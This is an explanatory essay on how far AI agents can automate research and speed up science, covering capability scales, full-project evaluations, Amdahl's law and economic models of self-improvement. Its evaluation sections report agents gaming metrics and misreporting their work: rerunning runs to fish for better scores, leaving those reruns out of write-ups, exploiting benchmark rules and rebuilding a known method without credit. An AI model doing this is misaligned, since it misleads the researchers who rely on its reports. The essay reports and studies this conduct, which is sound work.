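Researchers can also grade each ability separately instead of using a single order. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does this in its AI Capability Indicators, which have nine scales of five levels each. Three cover seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, critical thinking (with metacognition) and knowledge (with learning and memory). The OECD published the scales as a beta because it wants more input from AI researchers and psychologists.

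A system's profile is its set of levels on these scales. The OECD rated the most advanced language models at about Level 3 for language, but ChatGPT 4o at only Level 2 for social interaction. These ratings describe older systems, and newer ones might score higher. Uneven ratings are consistent with the OECD's approach, which allows a system to reach Level 3 for language before or after it does for social interaction.

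For a forecaster, the main advantage of rating each ability separately is that different sciences can have different requirements, and so different dates, whereas a single overall level would give one date for all of them. Suppose research in mathematics requires Level 4 in language and problem solving, while cell biology also requires Level 4 in manipulation, the ability to handle objects. If a forecaster expects AI to reach Level 4 in language in 2027, problem solving in 2029 and manipulation in 2034, AI could do the mathematics in 2029 and the biology in 2034.

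But nobody has shown which levels a science requires, and the OECD's scales weren't designed for this purpose. To reach Level 5 for problem solving, a system must solve complex problems across science, law, education and medicine, but it must also form long-term relationships and detect bullying. A system could make major discoveries in physics and miss that level because it lacks social skills. On the creativity scale, the lower levels concern the value, novelty and surprise of a system's output, while the higher ones concern the system's intentions, self-assessment and ability to adapt, so a landmark proof might not raise its level.

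Systems can also develop abilities out of order within a single scale, because each scale combines several abilities. Language models have the Level 3 ability to work on problems stated in everyday words, but the OECD found them closer to Level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle. Two systems can also share a level for nearly opposite reasons. Sony's robot dog AIBO and ChatGPT 4o are both at Level 2 for social interaction. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems, while ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body.

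Profiles are also harder to forecast and compare. Nine scales with five levels each allow almost two million (5⁹) possible profiles, though many are unlikely because the abilities tend to improve together. If one system is better at language and another at vision, neither is ahead overall unless someone decides how much each ability matters.

That decision can greatly change a forecast. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, but a commenter on the post by Hong and colleagues points out that this falls to about 24% under a scoring rule that penalises uneven profiles. Two forecasters could therefore start from the same results in ten domains and predict very different dates for human-level AI, depending on which score they extrapolated.

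## What tests of complete research projects show

On most scales, the levels near the top describe a system that can take a project from question to result. Zheng and colleagues require this of their "Scientist", and OpenAI expects its automated AI researcher to deliver larger research projects. High success rates on separate tasks don't show that a system can do this, because a researcher also has to choose a hypothesis, notice when an approach has failed and judge whether the answer is good enough. OpenAI's published success rates also cover only tasks of up to eight hours.

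Several groups other than the model developers have tested agents on complete research projects. Announced discoveries are a poor substitute for such tests because, as *FrontierMath Erdős* points out, nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

### Rediscovering a training technique

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to develop new post-training techniques that beat a strong existing baseline. Owen and Bye then compared their techniques' improvement over the baseline with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a paper the agents had never seen.

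SDPO lets a model learn from its mistakes. The model attempts a problem, receives feedback on what went wrong, and works out how it would have answered if it had had that feedback. Training then moves the answers it gives without feedback closer to the ones it gives with it.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for 125 days, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

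Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. If SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, Sol's technique would raise it to 51.5. This gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol copied, so 15% probably overstates Sol's innovation.

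Both agents also overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so this can make a useless method look good. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true score. The agents' records show that both knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

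A laboratory would therefore have to check everything such an agent reported, which reduces the value of having it do the research. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much the agents were deliberately cheating and how much they were confused.

Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when Owen and Bye gave it the text. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

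The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already worked, while many human projects fail. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as good as SDPO either. The test covers only one technique so far, but Epoch AI plans to add more.

### Questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave its agents a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on questions with no such score. It used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent received each paper's main question and had to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference, a method that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

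Earlier projects sent AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers who didn't know the papers' origin. The AI company Sakana got one of its three papers past the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. But conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. With ten papers that each have a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one success is 65%.

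One of the two questions was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for processors and full internet access. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but gave no hints about the research.

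The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing. In the second paper, the agent tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They didn't get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, as 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand had expected. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

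The agents lacked the judgement to develop those ideas. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Neither agent changed direction substantially after the first ten hours.

The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the problems that the human graders later found and did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another test of full research runs, likewise concludes that nobody should rely on the Stanford tool alone.

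These agents could arguably qualify for the top level of Zheng and colleagues' scale, because they took an open-ended problem from hypothesis to interpretation with very little human intervention, and that level doesn't require the work to be good. They would not meet Gao and colleagues' condition for a scientist, which includes original hypotheses. Few people would accept their papers as evidence of an automated AI researcher, although OpenAI has published no minimum quality for that goal.

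The grades may be unreliable. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Two questions are also a very small sample. But the AI reviewer, which had no competing approach of its own, also rejected the papers.

The software around the model may have caused some of the failures. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), which republishes a report from *Nature*, mentions experts who think that tighter constraints on the agents would fix some of them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for the model, and saw nearly all the same problems. But Codex is a general tool, so software designed for research might still do better.

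Older models had similar weaknesses. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 and found them promising at research that mainly involved coding. They were worse at designing algorithms and at long projects, where they were impatient and managed resources poorly.

### Sixty-eight open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can determine whether an answer is right, so *FrontierMath Erdős* tests agents on problems that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems listed as open on his website. He looked for difficult, interesting problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. The set should therefore contain fewer of the obscure, easy problems that made up much of the earlier Erdős results.

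An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to work. It has no internet access, but it can search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program that the agent can't access checks that the proof is complete and addresses the exact statement given.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

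Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

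The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. The extra attempts included repeated solutions of problems 74 and 126, so the higher figure doesn't mean that solutions became four times as expensive to find.

Astra's result on Problem 1 may be the most notable, but it doesn't count towards the 3% because even the cheaper solution went $105 over the fixed budget. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of members has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

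A single failure is also weak evidence that a problem is beyond Astra. Astra solved problem 548 once in three tries. If its chance of solving some other problem is also one in three, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 unsolved problems, with two to five attempts on each, and none succeeded. Most are probably beyond Astra at such budgets, but a few may not be.

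The five solutions would probably rate at least A2 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy and significance axes, because the agent worked alone and Bloom selected the problems for their importance. Their exact significance is harder to judge until mathematicians have studied the proofs. The benchmark may underestimate what Astra can do, because an agent can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean.

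A complete project in mathematics usually begins with finding a good question. Bloom supplied the question here, so even a perfect score would not show whether a system could choose what to work on.

### What a clear metric changes

An agent that writes proofs in Lean can verify each one, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no comparable check. This may explain much of the difference between the results, because an agent with a reliable check can try many ideas and discard the bad ones.

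*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports this explanation. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, the same model whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected, to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sharing their scores.

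A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that it achieves, (raw score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so an agent can't score well by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the others. With two benchmarks, a method that achieves 90% and 40% of the possible improvement scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while one that achieves 90% and 0% scores zero.

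The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours. The leading methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

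Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct contest. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers couldn't revise their submitted ideas after seeing the scores. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. The researchers might easily have corrected some of these ideas if they had seen which benchmark was failing.

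The agents still cost less than a human researcher. At about $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960 in model time, compared with the $1,200 that Anthropic would pay one researcher for eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the processors used for training.

A method can also improve the metric it is judged on while harming abilities the metric doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any single drop could be chance, but drops in all ten cases suggest that the methods do impair instruction following.

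Agents can also game a metric. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, as the agents in InnovationEval had done. None of the 39 became a reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind among their agents, which had no single number to maximise and so had less to gain from a rerun. These agents also tended to drop attractive claims that the evidence didn't support.

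*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which agents try to shorten the time needed to train a small image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable cut it to 1.828 seconds, about 8% less, with a new way of shrinking the images. Fable also proposed changes that exploited the rules without speeding up the training, and people had to do substantial regrading to separate these from real improvements.

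InnovationEval shows that a clear metric isn't enough by itself. Its agents had one, along with 3,000 GPU-hours each, while Chen and colleagues' 150 or so methods took only about 75 GPU-hours of training for each behaviour. But the small models in Chen and colleagues' study had a lot of room for improvement, and the agents could use known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. InnovationEval's agents had to find something new that would beat a strong baseline.

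The agents can produce more unusual methods when required to. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning methods received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas and performed at least as well on the target benchmarks, though one did worse in a separate behavioural test. An AI judge's rating is weak evidence of originality, but these results are a reason not to assume that the agents can only repeat the literature.

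Chen and colleagues' results are most relevant to levels that describe well-defined work, such as OpenAI's research intern. People chose the behaviours, assembled the benchmarks and wrote the rules, and the agents did nearly everything after that. A system at OpenAI's second level might have to decide for itself what to measure.

A newer test, FrontierML, examines that ability using 25 open problems in machine learning. The startup Synthetic Sciences released it in November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), an agent has 12 hours and access to powerful processors but can't see how the evaluators will score its work, so it has to devise its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust that measure.

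None of the five models tested reached the "high-performance" level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 0.523 on a normalised scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Radar Digital doesn't explain what a score of 1 represents or how people would score in the same 12 hours, so it is hard to say how far the models fell short. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, which should help others judge the results.

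### Tests in the natural sciences

These results all come from machine learning and mathematics, where an agent can do the whole project on a computer. For the natural sciences, Kirgis and colleagues point to a similar study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in which specialised AI systems produce full research papers and experts compare each one with an original paper written by people.

This design has two weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues avoided. The original papers are already public, so a system may have seen the answer in training, and the graders did not do the original research. A good score would also be little evidence of skill at laboratory work unless the system had to collect new data. In Anthropic's enzyme project, for example, people did all the physical experiments.

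### Larger budgets and newer models

A low score at a fixed budget measures one system under one set of conditions. More computing power can raise the score, as Astra's three additional Erdős solutions show, but only if the agents are able to use it. The two runs in the shadow evaluations used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, even though the agents knew how much was left and had instructions encouraging them to spend it. A budget of $30,000 would probably have made little difference. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also concludes that computing power was not the bottleneck in its tests.

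More computing therefore seems most useful when an agent can tell whether an answer is good. Only one of a thousand attempts at a proof has to succeed, because Lean can identify the correct one. Generating a thousand mediocre papers would help less, because a person would have to read them to judge their quality.

Newer models can change the results faster than larger budgets do. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the Erdős problems, while its successor solved two at the same price. Epoch AI (2026) now lists 17 of the problems as solved, counting solutions by both people and AI. Owen and Bye similarly expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on InnovationEval.

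There is less evidence about judgement on open-ended questions, because each shadow evaluation requires an unpublished paper and days of its authors' time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released successors to all three models.

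## From automated tasks to faster science

AI can speed up research by taking over some of the tasks while people do the rest, which is mostly how OpenAI and Anthropic use it now. How much time this saves depends on how long those tasks used to take and on what else was holding up the work.

### Amdahl's law

The usual starting point is a formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who set out the idea behind it in 1967. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of the work go s times faster. The rest of the work still takes 1 − p. The faster part used to take p and now takes p/s. The whole project therefore takes (1 − p) + p/s, and the speed-up is:

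1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Claude leads 26% of the AI research that Anthropic measured. If those tasks used to take 26% of the time and Claude now did them instantly, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do at least half of the work, even if it worked instantly. If it were four times as fast as people, it would have to do two-thirds.

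| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | 4 times | 10 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.29 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.08 | 5.26 | 10 |

In the top row, replacing AI that is four times as fast with instant AI adds very little. Giving AI more of the work adds much more.

The share p has to be a share of the time the work took before AI. In the invented laboratory used earlier to compare weightings, AI led 70% of the tasks, but those tasks made up only 40% of the hours. Using 70% would give a maximum speed-up of 3.3, whereas the correct share, 40%, gives 1.7.

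### Where the formula misleads

A maximum of 1.35 is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. One likely reason is that AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. The formula can include this work by adding up the new time for each kind. If AI made the 26% go four times as fast and the 64% go 1.5 times as fast, and didn't help with the remaining 10%, the project would take 0.26/4 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 = 0.59 of the original time. That is a speed-up of 1.7, compared with only 1.24 without the help at AL3. The two speeds are invented, but the example shows that most of the gain could come from work outside the 26%.

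AI can also add work that nobody did before, and some of it takes up the time saved. If Claude did its 26% instantly but checking the results took 10% of the original project time, the speed-up would fall from 1.35 to 1/(0.74 + 0.10) = 1.19. Other new work is useful. A team that can write experiment code in an hour may test ideas it would once have dropped, so the project takes as long as before but produces a better result. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this improvement because it only compares how long the same work takes.

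Another complication is that people and machines work in parallel. If a team spends four weeks writing analysis code during a six-week training run, getting the code instantly doesn't finish the project any sooner. But if the whole team is waiting for one engineer's code, speeding up that task can save more time than its small share of staff hours suggests.

OpenAI reports some evidence that agents reduce this kind of waiting. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve other systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. When an agent solves such a problem, the researcher doesn't have to wait for a colleague, and the colleague can keep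 working.

Computing power may be the limiting factor in AI research. Suppose a company has enough processors to run 100 experiments a month, and its staff used to prepare 60. With AI, they prepare 240. The company can run only 100 of these, about 1.7 times as many as before, and the other 140 have to wait. After that, better coding agents make the queue longer without producing more results.

The processors also have to run the agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It also cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

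A company short of processors could try to reduce the computing each experiment needs. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. It argues that software progress might therefore keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware. This seems plausible for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less so for ideas whose benefits appear only at full scale. One study's estimates of how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experimental computing were inconclusive.

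### From code to released software

Software development has better data on how gains shrink between a task and a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They followed three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task on their own.

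Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one from the same calendar week a year earlier, since many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same week might have been using it privately. These are the combined effects of adopting all three generations:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
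| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests, or changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases, or versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Each generation of tools showed the same pattern. Autocomplete alone increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean more of one can make up for less of the other.

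A simple model with two equally important inputs shows what 0.25 implies. If x is the amount of code and h is the human effort at the later stages, both starting at 1, output is (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3). With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The eightfold increase in code that gave a factor of 2.8 in Kwa's square-root calculation would give 1.26 here.

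This is also much less than the factor of two that Amdahl's law allows when half the work becomes instant. Amdahl's law gives a higher figure because it assumes people can spend the time they save on the remaining work, while the calculation with 0.25 keeps human effort at the later stages fixed. A company that moves its programmers to reviewing and planning could therefore do better than 1.26 if they are good at it.

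The findings aren't from a randomised trial, so a developer might have adopted an agent because she was about to start a large project and would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing comparison developers who were equally active on the adoption date and in the 12 weeks before it. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a release may contain more improvements than it used to.

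Demirer and colleagues also looked for effects on users in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, with sharp increases in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were worse or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

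The closest equivalent in science would be more papers without more findings that other researchers use. The comparison is limited because an app competes for users' attention, whereas a model that scores higher is immediately useful to an AI company. Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply outside software, and their data don't cover software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the code behind AI research.

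### Capability trends at OpenAI and across the field

For AI research, the nearest thing to a measure of final output is how quickly new models improve. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, the trend is 16.4 points a year, 1.17 times the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's. Even if that gap reflects more than differences between the two sets of tests, it is far smaller than the elevenfold increase in agent running time per researcher at OpenAI between May and October 2026.

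Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen linearly since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while scores for models that don't reason in this way have risen by 6 points a year. The shift to reasoning models is clearly visible in the data, but there is no visible further change after researchers began using agents heavily.

The agents may still have had an effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies in industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Agents may have supplied the extra effort that kept AI progress on its straight line, in which case progress would have slowed without them. Any effect would also show up late, because a model released in October contains ideas from months earlier, and Epoch AI's public index leaves out unreleased models.

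A rising index can also overstate the improvement in everyday research. Naam argues that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time in real use grew far more slowly than expected from benchmark trends. Some index gains may therefore do little to help the researchers who are supposed to produce the next ones.

### When the feedback loop would sustain itself

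Each better model can help develop the next. Cunningham and eight other economists ask when this feedback would be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers, the supply of processors and other outside inputs stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They add that full automation wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since new ideas could become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

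Their model follows a loop with three links:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach a given level.
- More capable AI adds to research effort, a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI agents and experiments.
- More research effort produces better algorithms.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

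return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

To see why, suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 1.3% improvement after one trip round the loop. The next trip brings about 1.7%, and the gains keep growing. If the first trip brings only 0.6%, the next brings about 0.4%, and the gains shrink toward zero.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They measure capability as e raised to the power of the score on Epoch AI's index, so that one extra point means the same proportional gain anywhere on the scale. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on how index scores rise with computing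 power. The remaining link would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this last link, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped programmers at all. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview works out to about 9% a point when spread over those 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Since 9% is below 15%, they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

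The 9% is probably too high as an average. The staff may have overestimated their gain, and they were estimating the effect on labour, which is only part of research effort. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is an average gain of only 3% a point.

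But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If AI contributed nothing over the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8, the recent figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is growing, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists one published estimate of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Using ten instead of three, with all else equal, raises the return to research to ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. The estimate of 9% would then be enough. The conclusion therefore depends on which published estimate one uses and isn't a firm finding. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't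 find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled makes the loop look stronger, but it doesn't contradict the paper, because progress can be twice as fast and still depend on adding staff and processors each year. A direct test would require an AI company to stop adding them, which none is likely to do voluntarily. According to Zvi, a commentator who expects rapid acceleration, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

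### Spurts and narrow gains

An acceleration could begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the computing power, even reducing one to zero would only halve the total. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing power instead of working time. Some processes can also improve only so far. Code that already uses a processor at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

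AI may also use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a company that starts using agents would see a burst of easy improvements and then slower progress, until it got agents that could make the harder ones.

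There is some evidence that agents are getting better at the harder parts. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing well between research options is one ability that people have expected to remain a human bottleneck.

For science in general, the most important limit may be that AI gets better only at certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for the loop to work, so AI could become much better at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at everything else. Epoch AI similarly warns that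 the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. Progress in the narrow capabilities could still lead to progress in other work, for example if AI researchers discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

### Experiments, trials and verification

Laboratory science has several of these harder-to-check tasks, along with steps that take a fixed amount of time. In the nerve-cell laboratory described earlier, even instant AI can only shorten a project from 20 weeks to 12, because researchers must still wait for the cells.

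AI might help more by choosing better experiments. Suppose one project in ten at the laboratory leads to a useful drug candidate. If the laboratory runs one project at a time, a success takes 200 weeks on average. If AI does the scientists' work instantly but chooses projects no better than they did, a success takes 120 weeks. If AI leaves the scientists' workload unchanged but picks projects that succeed one time in five, a success takes 100 weeks. Better choices would therefore save more time than instant work, even though they wouldn't shorten any single project. With both improvements, a success would take 60 weeks, and the laboratory would make discoveries more than three times as fast.

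An AI system's judgement about what to test may matter more to a laboratory than the number of ideas it can produce. A chemistry group that can make ten compounds a month gains nothing from a list of a thousand suggestions unless the ten it chooses from the list are better than the ten its chemists would have picked. The group finds out only after making and testing them, and each bad compound uses up one of that month's ten places. A bad proof can be ruled out much faster, because the proof checker Lean can reject it within minutes.

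Clinical trials are slower still. A drug might take two years to design, two to test in cells and animals, and six to test in patients. If AI designed it instantly, patients would get it after eight years instead of ten, which is 1.25 times as fast. AI could still increase the number of useful drugs per year by supplying better candidates for trials, though each trial would take as long as before.

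Current AI systems are much better at answering scientific questions than at doing science. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that leading models outperform human chemists on average on a benchmark of chemistry questions, but score below 20% when they have to replicate the results of astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a benchmark based on research papers, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. These figures are from the 2026 index, and newer models may do better. But even a perfect score on the astrophysics replications or PaperArena wouldn't show that a system could run a laboratory, because neither involves physical experiments.

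In medicine, researchers have mostly tested AI on the easier kind of task. A review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A high exam score may be a good sign, but it is weak evidence that a hospital using the AI would diagnose patients or complete trials any faster.

Laboratories also sometimes need a specialized model rather than a general one. According to R&D World, a protein model with 111 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) beat the previous leading methods on a protein benchmark. A genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one nearly 200 times its size. A forecaster who watched only the largest general models would miss these models, just as they would have missed AlphaFold.

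Even outside research, gains in capability take time to show up as output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

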